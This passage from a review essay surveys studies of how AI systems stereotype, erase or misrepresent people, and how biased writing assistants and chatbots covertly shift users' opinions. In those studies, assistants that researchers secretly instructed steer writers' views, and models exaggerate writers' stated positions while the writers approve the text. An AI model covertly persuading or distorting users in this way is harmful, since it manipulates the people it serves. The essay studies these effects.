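3. For each occupation, a statistical test picked out the words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. This produced separate lists for women and men, both when the model had chosen the gender and when the prompt had.
4. The researchers compared the lists by meaning. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together.

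To compare a list *C* with a list *T*, they found the distance from each word in *C* to its nearest neighbour in *T* and averaged these distances. Call this average CH(*C*, *T*). The score for a list *S* is CH(*S*, *W*) − CH(*S*, *M*), where *W* and *M* are the lists from prompts that asked for women and men. A negative score means that *S* is closer to the words for women. For example, GPT-4o-mini's typical words included "startup" and "technical" when it made an engineer a man without being told to, and "venture" when the prompt asked for a man. If the words on the first list were on average 0.8 from the women's list and 0.6 from the men's, the score would be 0.2.

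In most occupations, women appeared more often than they do in labour statistics. But in every occupation and model that the researchers scored, the women's lists were closer to *W* and the men's to *M*. The models therefore described a doctor differently depending on the doctor's gender. The similarity was greater in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o-mini also wrote about more women.

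Words related to empathy, yoga, inspiration and diversity were typical of women's biographies across many occupations, and words related to sports were typical of men's. A user who reads one biography of an empathetic doctor has no reason to give it a low rating. Mickel and colleagues agree that such words need not be a problem in a single text, but argue that the pattern is harmful. For instance, if women are always the advocates for diversity, they argue, fixing discrimination starts to look like women's job.

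That interpretation is easier to dispute than the statistics, because the study did not test how the texts affect readers. The method also needs at least 10% of each gender in an occupation, so it leaves out the most one-sided occupations. It is also laborious, because collecting 100 texts for each gender required about 1,000 texts per occupation and prompt, on average.

### Different tasks, different results

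An audit that finds no stereotypes in one task may find them in another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on seven tasks, using about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including race, caste and accent. In the paper's opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin (high caste) or a Chamar (low caste) should lead a temple committee. But when the same model fills in a blank in a sentence about a person considered "pure and sacred", it picks the Brahmin.

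The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model gave the stereotypical answer. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of prompts that asked it to choose between people for a role or resource, but it gave the stereotypical answer every time it chose, for a score of 1.00. When asked to complete sentences about the same groups, it refused less than 2% of prompts and scored 0.57. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 on a task that asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, so it mostly went against the stereotype.

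Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but leaves them in place elsewhere. Their results only partly support this. Models refused more often when asked to choose between people, the most obvious test of bias. But when they answered, they followed the stereotype 98% of the time, compared with 82% in sentence completion, a subtler test. The scores are also hard to compare because the researchers treat 0.5 as neutral throughout, even though a model that picked at random among four castes would choose the Brahmin only a quarter of the time.

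The results do support the simpler claim that testing one task is not enough to detect bias. Kumar and colleagues recommend a separate score for each task because an average can hide bias. A model that scored 0.16 on one task and 0.87 on another would average about 0.5 and look unbiased.

They also found that models refused to link low castes with bad qualities in 8.7% of prompts, but refused to link high castes with good ones in only 1.0%. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. A company that looked only for insults would miss the flattering half of the stereotype, which users are probably also less likely to report.

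### Measuring what is missing

To test for erasure, an auditor has to specify what the outputs should have contained. Mickel and colleagues did this for non-binary people, who make up about 1.6% of the US population. Each model wrote 200 texts for each of 63 occupations without instructions about gender, so about 200 of its 12,600 texts would have matched the population share. The measured share was 0% in every occupation for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, and in 35 occupations for GPT-4o-mini. The program counted a person as non-binary only if the text used a related term, so it could have missed some, but it probably didn't miss 200.

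*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, by Liu, Goel and colleagues, sets out what such a claim needs. On their definition, an output erases something if it gives it less emphasis than a better alternative would. They illustrate this with an automatic summary of a news article, which says that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". An auditor who suspects erasure has to specify six things:

- the target, meaning whatever may have disappeared, here the role of the police;
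- the object of analysis, here the summary;
- the base knowledge that the output should reflect, here the article;
- the background conditions, meaning the wider pattern that makes the omission harmful, here a habit in the media of obscuring police violence;
- the alternative, here "police officers shot and killed him";
- the de-emphasis, meaning how the output plays the target down, here by a phrase that names no one as the shooter.

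Every summary leaves things out, so an omission can be identified as erasure only by comparing the summary with a better alternative. That alternative can include only information from the base knowledge, so a summary does not erase someone's nationality if the article never mentioned it. In this example, an auditor who has read the article can establish erasure from one summary, so a large sample is not always needed. A user who asked for the summary to avoid reading the article will probably not notice the omission.

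Many studies of erasure leave the alternative vague. Liu and colleagues discuss one that measured how likely a language model was to complete "I am from" with the name of each country, and compared this with the share of the world's English speakers who live there. They ask why the two should match, since the auditor could equally have used the share of the model's users who live in each country. Another study found that models wrote less about culture when describing countries in the Global South than in the Global North. It stated no alternative, but the implied one seems to be equal amounts for every country.

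An auditor of the generator that drew only North Indian brides would also have to choose a standard. The auditor might want southern ceremonies in proportion to the region's population, an equal share for each major tradition, or at least one southern wedding on every page of results, and a generator could pass one of these tests and fail the others. The auditor would also need labels for clothing and ritual, and someone who can tell a wedding in Karnataka from one in Punjab, because an audit that counted only women or Indians would miss that a woman from Karnataka had been drawn in North Indian dress.

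## What do members of depicted groups see that general raters do not?

Someone from Karnataka would probably notice that a bride was wearing North Indian dress. But few of a company's raters are likely to come from Karnataka, and many of the people a generator depicts never use it, so their objections barely affect the average rating, if they reach the company at all.

Suppose 1,000 people rate an output, and 30 of them (3%) belong to the group it depicts. Those 30 give it 2 out of 5, and the other 970 give it 4.2. The average is 4.13 (0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 4.2), only 0.07 lower than if the 30 had agreed with everyone else. If individual scores vary by about a point, a gap that small between the averages of two models with 1,000 ratings each could easily be due to chance.

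The problem would be obvious if the company averaged the group's scores separately. With 30 raters from the group, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points, well below the gap of 2.2. But a thumbs-down doesn't show who gave it, and a panel of 100 would include only about three members of the group. Even a separate average would show only that the group disliked the output, so someone would still have to ask members why.

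### What interviews add to rankings

In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024), 133 crowdworkers each chose 20 of 50 Stable Diffusion images of "a person" and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, with the image closest to their expectations at the top and the furthest at the bottom. The researchers also interviewed 14 people who used Stable Diffusion. These participants ranked images of their own gender or nationality, such as "woman from Egypt", and explained their choices.

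Only 8 of the 133 crowdworkers were from Asia, where more than half of the world's people live. The crowdworkers' rankings suggest that the generator's most typical images were not what people expected. When software ranked the 50 images by how similar each was to the others, the image that crowdworkers most often placed in the top two rows came 40th, and 39 people put the third most typical image at the very bottom. But the crowdworkers hardly agreed about what they expected. Only 19 placed the favourite in the top two rows, compared with about eight by chance. They also gave no reasons for their rankings, so we can't tell whether anybody felt misrepresented.

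Interviews can reveal harms that ratings miss. One woman found the images of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but she belonged to an Indigenous community, and none of the 50 images looked like her. She might have rated them as accurate and still felt erased. Nonbinary interviewees objected that the generator drew nonbinary people as slightly altered women, or "women-lite", as one of them put it. A woman from Venezuela was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of her ranking because the generator's safety filter had blacked out 8 of the 50 images of Venezuelan women as too sexual.

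Some of the interviewees' complaints did not require inside knowledge. Anyone who saw all 50 images of "a person from Bangladesh" could have noticed that they showed hardly any women. The interviewers also asked people whether they saw themselves in the images, which encouraged interviewees to look for omissions. The study therefore can't separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effects of seeing many images and being prompted to look for omissions. The complaint about the Indigenous community is the best evidence that membership matters, because most outsiders would not have known to look for that community.

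Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to harms that affect historically marginalised groups. In the example of the 1,000 raters, giving the 30 members half the total weight would lower the average from 4.13 to 3.1. The company would then notice the problem, but it would have no obvious reason to choose half rather than a tenth.

### Thick evaluation

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used focus groups instead of scores to study how people judge AI-generated images of their own culture. The 36 participants knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Each attended two 90-minute sessions and suggested prompts in between. The researchers generated images for 120 prompts, and each participant reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts. Participants described three kinds of failure: the generators did not recognise cultural subjects, defaulted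 to the dominant culture, or repeated tropes about South Asia.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that somebody closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant to the person who saw it. A thin evaluation checks whether the objects in an image look right, while a thick one assesses what the image means to the people whose culture it shows.

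The study's 37 participants (11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India) first wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented on their own set privately, so that the group would not influence their first reactions. The researchers asked whether each image was a good representation but deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". Participants then met in workshops of about four hours, where they discussed the images, tried to improve them by rewriting the prompts, and talked about how to evaluate them.

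The researchers sorted participants' comments into five dimensions. Only the first is close to what an accuracy rating is meant to measure.

- **Incorrectness:** something with one real form looks wrong. The generator could not draw the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka.
- **Missingness:** something people would expect is absent. One participant never saw a beach in the images of Sri Lanka, although it is an island.
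- **Specificity:** the details belong to a different group. A Pakistani participant thought that the long dresses and hijabs in one image looked more Arab.
- **Coherence:** the details do not belong together. In an image of women at a press club, the women wore jewellery and seemed to be at a picnic, but a participant explained that women go there to protest.
- **Connotation:** the image suggests something unwelcome about the culture, even if everything in it could be real.

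An image can contain no factual errors and still stereotype the people it shows. Many Pakistani men have beards, so a rater checking an image of bearded Pakistani men for mistakes would find none. But one participant in the Pakistani workshop complained that "everyone has beards in these photos" and pointed out a man in the room who had none. To the participants, the beards evoked a Western stereotype of Pakistanis. An auditor could count beards across a large sample, but would first have to know that beards matter. Audits of image generators often count gender and skin tone instead, and Qadri and colleagues note that skin tone is not an important distinction in every culture.

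Local knowledge can also change what counts as diversity. A participant from Kashmir said that adding women in hijabs might make images more diverse in Western countries, but most people in Kashmir are Muslim. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women as well. Adding hijabs everywhere would make images of Kashmir less diverse.

Participants believed that outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals. One admitted that he would have the same problem judging images of Africa. The participants' claim is plausible, since people tend to prefer images that match their beliefs, but the study did not test it by showing the same images to outsiders.

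### Turning local knowledge into a checklist

A company can't hold a four-hour workshop with every community each time it updates a model. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn what people say in workshops into tests a company could reuse. Their 27 participants were 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects important to its culture.

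1. Participants looked at 10 or 16 images of each object, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether a company should show them to the public.
2. They listed what a good image of the object must include or avoid, and explained why.
3. The researchers turned the points that participants agreed on into 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria per object. An image passes only if it meets all of them.
4. The researchers generated 50 new images of each object with five models. For each object, the researcher who had run its workshops applied the criteria by hand, and GPT-4o applied them automatically.

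An image of a guide cane, for example, must show white sections and a tip at the bottom, and the cane must not look like a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so an image that confuses the two fails to show something distinctive about blind people's lives.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write criteria without help from the community. Its list for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was mostly right. But its list for the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch, required a screen or other visual display. The community's list rules out devices with screens, because blind users can't read them. A company using GPT-4o's list would have rejected good images and accepted bad ones.

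Using the community's criteria, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. But because most images failed, a judge could also reach high agreement by failing every image. The last column of this table, calculated from the published pass rates, shows how often such a judge would have agreed with the researchers.

| Object | Images the researchers passed | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from failing every image |
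|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o beat the rule of failing everything only for the guide cane. It passed 17% of the boats, although the researchers passed none, and it recognised only 22% of the acceptable board games. The rule would be useless in practice because it could not distinguish a good generator from a bad one, but the comparison shows that 83% agreement can mean little.

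GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers also varied by criterion. It agreed with them 98% of the time about whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time about whether braille dots formed valid cells and 43% about the shape of the boat's stern. Johnson and colleagues note that many of the criteria it judged badly were highly important to the communities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

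People who had not been at the workshops sometimes struggled too. For each object, a second researcher who had not worked with the participants applied the criteria to the same images. The two researchers agreed at least 88% of the time for five of the objects, but only 64% for the guide cane, the one object for which many images passed. They disagreed partly because the second researcher took the word "sections" to mean that a cane needed at least two white sections, when one was enough. The company could fix that by rewriting the criterion. It is harder to write down how much embellishment is too much for a Kasavu saree, which the first researcher knew from listening to participants.

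### Asking local people to find failures

A checklist can test only for problems someone has already thought of, so *Going PLACES* used red-teaming by local students to find new ones. Partner universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab could each recruit up to 200 students, supervised by faculty. After workshops on AI safety, students typed prompts and saw 12 images for each, drawn from seven models. They submitted any image they considered harmful and labelled the type of harm, the group it targeted and how the prompt had produced it. Supervisors checked the submissions, and the result was 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images.

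Some of the failures would look ordinary to an outsider. When a student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, the model drew a child shaking hands with an elderly person, but the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. In Ghana, students objected to pictures of a man waving with his left hand and of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, both of which break local taboos. Some participants in Nigeria considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because cats are associated with witchcraft.

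The researchers then ran the submitted images through ShieldGemma 2, a model that detects unsafe images, and it classed 55.5% of them as safe. This is weak evidence of poor performance, because the model checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, not stereotypes. It classed half of the images that students had labelled as stereotypes or bias as unsafe, presumably for some other reason. However, it classed 85% of the images that students had labelled as sexually explicit as safe, even though it is meant to detect sexual content, so either it missed many such images or the students had stricter standards. The dataset contains no images that students judged harmless, so it can't be used to measure how often the model wrongly flags harmless images.

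The number of failures also does not show how common they are, because students were looking for them and the universities either set weekly quotas or paid for each prompt. Many prompts asked directly for something offensive, such as a man serving raw pork in a mosque. Whether a generator should refuse such requests is a separate question from whether it misrepresents people who made ordinary ones. The researchers leave open how models should respond to these conflicts with local norms.

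It is also unclear how much the local approach added. The researchers compared their prompts with those from an earlier online challenge, in which an estimated 57% of participants were from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both sets, but people typing freely would rarely write the same prompt. More of the online prompts mentioned something specific to a culture (74%, compared with 58% of the local prompts). These mentions were more often about art, while the local prompts had more about food, places, rituals and social customs. The harms that students explained in their own words are better evidence for the local approach than these counts.

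### Disagreement, burden and shared blind spots

A group of 8 or 14 people can reveal a harm that nobody had considered, but it can't show how many people in the community would agree. Participants may also be unlike the rest of their community. All the participants in *Going PLACES* were students, who are younger and more educated than the people around them and probably see more Western media. The 2023 focus groups required English, and the researchers thought their participants might mostly reflect the views of wealthier city dwellers.

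Members of a group often disagree. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, participants disagreed about the acceptability of a third of the workshop images. The share ranged from 13% for the boat to 63% for the board game. The finished criteria matched the majority's view on more than 80% of the images, but the researchers had used those images to write the criteria.

The researchers left out criteria that participants disputed, which made the lists simpler but lost some of what people had said. For example, participants disagreed about canes with red tape, which often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. The final list does not mention red tape, so a generator could put it on every cane and still pass. Blind participants also consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards to ones with ordinary keyboards, partly because they wanted more public investment in accessible technology.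 Both kinds exist, and the final list accepts both.

Discussion can produce a better answer than a vote. In the Pakistani workshop on thick evaluation, one participant defended images of women in traditional clothes because most women there dress that way. Another said that all the images showed the same culture, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Both could be right, because the first was defending each image and the second was objecting to the set. Ratings alone would have given the company a high score and a low one, without the reasons for either.

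This work can be hard on the people who do it. *Going PLACES* provided a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. Pay can also be very uneven. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, less than £5, in India. They also warn that communities may not benefit from taking part, since a company can collect the criteria and never improve its model. For some groups, taking part is itself a risk, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that many transgender people do not feel safe recording their gender.

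Finally, members of a group can overlook a stereotype or share it. Ghosh and colleagues point out that in the 2023 focus groups, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed that the generators made South Asia look Indian, but Indian participants did not. The Indian participants were South Asian too, but the generators treated their culture as the default. The same can happen within a country. When participants in the Pakistani workshop described celebrating Nauroz, one said she had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

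Members of an underrepresented group won't necessarily object either. Judging by the preferences Richter and colleagues recorded, even an all-women panel might approve a generator that mostly drew men as chief executives.

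## Do people notice when AI-assisted writing misrepresents or influences them?

People who ask an AI to write up their own opinion may not see how the text reads to people who don't already know what they meant. Their approval should still be worth more than a stranger's rating of a picture, because the text depicts them and nobody knows their opinion better.

### What readers made of text that writers had approved

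*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports both judgements of the same text. In the study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote about three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory.

1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
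2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received the rating, the reasons or the whole paragraph, and produced a paragraph of its own.
3. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two they would use to explain that opinion to someone.
4. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 dimensions. Each paragraph had about ten readers.

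Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and their edits were mostly very small. They preferred the AI's version 63% of the time, their own 16% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had.

Compared with the writers' own paragraphs, the AI's made the writers seem more extreme in their politics (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6), but less angry (3.7). Readers also found the AI's text far more informative (23.4) and took the writers to be more privileged. With the AI's version, the odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high, and the odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. The AI's paragraphs include the writers' edits,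 and the figures exclude AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own.

An AI's version of a paragraph can change readers' impression of the writer and still represent the writer more accurately, because people can misrepresent themselves. Suppose a writer rates their own confidence at 70, readers of their paragraph guess 55, and readers of the AI's version guess 75. The AI's version raises the guess by 20 points but reduces the error from 15 points to 5. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' answers with writers' self-reports and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate.

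The size of the distortion may depend on the setting. The writers were paid participants with little reason to polish a paragraph, and the AI changed impressions most where the writer's own text was weakest. Writers who had seemed unconfident came across as about 18 points more confident, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. The distortion was also smaller when the AI had more information from the writer. Across the 20 dimensions with a 0–100 scale, impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's numerical rating, and by 6.0 when it was given the full paragraph and asked to improve it.

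A model asked only to correct grammar can change what a text says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to edit the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. The students never saw these edits, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the changes.

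AI assistance doesn't always make opinions seem stronger. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. But the contrast with the UK study makes sense if a model exaggerates an opinion it is given and hedges when it is given none.

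### Did the writers know?

Röttger and colleagues also asked writers to rate how acceptable various distortions would be, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Writers were happy for AI to make their text seem clearer (81) or more informative (73), but not to make their politics seem more extreme (35). Yet they had just approved paragraphs that made their politics seem more extreme. Either they did not know about the distortion, or they accepted it in exchange for better writing.

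To find out which, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. About a quarter saw no message. The rest had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Some read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, some read that it tends to make text clearer and more relevant, and some read both. Writers who saw no message edited 23% of paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 58% of the time, and none of the messages changed either rate significantly.

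The researchers conclude that writers' preference for AI text probably isn't due to not knowing that it can distort their views. But someone who knows that AI tends to exaggerate opinions can still fail to notice that it has exaggerated theirs. A writer who reads the warning, checks the paragraph and finds nothing they disagree with may reasonably decide that this paragraph is an exception. With about 160 writers per group and three paragraphs each, the experiment was also small enough that it could easily have missed a five-point drop in preference for the AI's version.

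A more direct test would show writers how readers had rated both of their paragraphs and then ask them to choose. Writers who still chose the AI's version would be making a trade-off. But the test would need many readers. If readers' scores for the same paragraph typically vary by 20 points, ten readers per version give a margin of error of about 18 points on the difference, which is much larger than a distortion of 4.5 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 120 readers per version. The writer is only one reader, and not a blinded one, so has little chance of noticing a shift of that size. Like the gender skew of an image generator, the shift shows up only across many outputs.

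The evidence of a trade-off is better for changes that writers can feel. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. The comparison involved only about 70 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Still, the AI users reported a problem when asked about it, and a satisfaction rating alone would not have revealed it.

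### Why less distorted text was less popular

If warnings don't help, a developer could try to change the text. In another experiment, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues compared two methods of reducing political exaggeration with an unmodified version. The first method added an instruction that told the model about the problem and asked it to preserve the writer's position, but this made no significant difference.

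The second method trained two models on reader ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem, based on the writer's list of reasons. The other predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem. The system generated ten candidate paragraphs and gave the writer the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph, penalizing exaggeration more than understatement. The exaggeration readers perceived fell by about half, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

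But writers preferred the modified AI's version to their own 49% of the time, compared with 59% for the unmodified AI's version. Paragraphs that seemed less extreme also seemed less confident, clear and knowledgeable, which were qualities writers valued. Part of the drop may also be due to a difference in how the modified system produced its candidates. Either way, a company that chose between the two versions by user preference would have kept the one that misrepresented people more.

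Readers may act on these impressions. In a trust game, 802 new readers each chose how much of 20p to give a paragraph's writer, knowing that the writer would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did.

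Both advantages were larger for pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that distortion specifically causes the effects. But the AI changed impressions most where the original was weak, so the human paragraphs in those pairs were probably worse. Readers could have trusted the people who wrote them less simply because the writing was bad.

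### How suggestions change what writers think

A writing assistant can influence its user's opinion as well as misstate it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using GPT-3, a now very old model. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

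The researchers had 500 other people label the opinion in each sentence participants wrote. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the side their assistant favoured. After the task, the researchers also asked participants whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media. The assistant that criticised social media moved answers about as far in the other direction.

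Jakesch and colleagues measured awareness with two further statements. When the assistant shared their view, only 10% of participants disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% when it opposed them. When the assistant shared their view, about 34% agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", compared with 20% when it did not.

These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, so people who noticed the slant could still have agreed with the first statement. Some suggestions were also balanced. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, but only 62% of its completions of sentences that participants had started. Most people who denied being influenced may have been right, too. A ten-point difference between groups could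 arise if only one person in ten changed their answer, and more than one in ten reported some influence. The study did not record anyone's opinion before the task, so it can't show whether the people who reported influence were the ones who changed their answers.

A later study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University did measure opinions beforehand. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with AI suggestions that favoured testing. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the effect of the suggestions did not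 come only from learning new arguments.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could see whether the same people changed their answers. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This wording has the same weakness as the wording in the 2023 study. Both experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they do not show how long the shift lasted.

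Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, who made up about 30% of those who saw them in the first experiment. A company that tracked only how often users accept suggestions would therefore miss some of the influence.

### What writers recognise when they watch a replay

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied awareness in more detail. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a biased assistant, then watched a replay of their session that showed every suggestion as it had appeared. An interviewer paused the replay at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

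The researchers describe a process they call reactive writing. A writer pauses to think, and a suggestion appears before they have finished the thought. They stop looking for their own idea and consider whether they agree with the suggestion. If they more or less agree, they accept it, then add examples from their own life or reword it to sound more like themselves. The finished text feels like their own even though the assistant supplied the topic.

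Participants said they had been in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied being influenced, pointing out that they had not used some of the suggestions. But people who reject a suggestion may still write about its topic, as two participants did when they argued against the assistant. Others noticed a change when they watched the replay. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another admitted they had "deviated from my original neutral stance" and was fine with it.

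A few participants noticed the bias while they were writing, and one called the suggestions "skewed". Because the interviewer stops at each suggestion, the replay may lead people to find influence they would not otherwise have reported.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that someone wrote about a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may exist because people's topics influenced the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had already written. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable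 one wrote more about global connections.

### When warnings work

In the second Cornell experiment, researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others immediately after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

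Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such models can sound confident when wrong and can be instructed to persuade or to present one side. The notice cut the change in people's attitudes by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for did not clearly reduce the change further.

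The difference may lie in who seems to be making the argument. A chatbot's argument is a message from someone else, so a warned user can discount it. A writing assistant's argument becomes part of the user's own text, and a user who has agreed with it and added examples from their own life has less reason to be suspicious. No experiment has compared the two settings directly, and these studies also used different models, topics and warnings.

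After the warning, people were much harder to persuade, but their trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. A trust rating would not have shown how much the chatbot was influencing them, with or without the warning.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In the co-writing experiments, people used a biased assistant to write about the issue it was biased on. Ordinary use offers far fewer opportunities to influence people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came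 up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Covert persuasion changed the share of people supporting a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation changed it by about 21 points.

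The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity was not the only reason, since the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument. A passing mention is also much weaker than a debate, and covert conversations typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open conversations.

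The comparison may overstate the open conversation's relative effect, because people answered the survey immediately after it, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that some would have. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it, the participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

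Some user ratings did reveal the covert persuasion. Compared with people using the unmodified chatbot, the covert group agreed more that the chatbot "felt biased" and that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These results count against any general claim that users cannot notice hidden influence, but the differences are small, only just statistically significant, and come from people who knew that the study might expose them to persuasion. A company could still detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations with about 1,000 users in each group if it asked them whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Trust and actual use did not differ between the groups, so a company that measured only those would not have detected the persuasion.

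Noticing persuasion did not protect people from it, either. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on persuasive intent and 1.28 higher on bias, yet it still changed many minds. A test needs to measure separately whether people recognise persuasion and whether it works on them.

### Testing text that users approve

Readers who don't know which text had AI help can show how a text represents its writer if they compare it with one the same person wrote before seeing the AI's version. If the person writes the comparison text afterwards, the AI's topics could end up in it, as the sessions studied by Bhat and colleagues suggest. Writers and readers should also answer the same questions, so that the tester can tell a misrepresentation from an improvement. The results describe the assistant's average behaviour and cannot show whether a particular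 paragraph is faithful.

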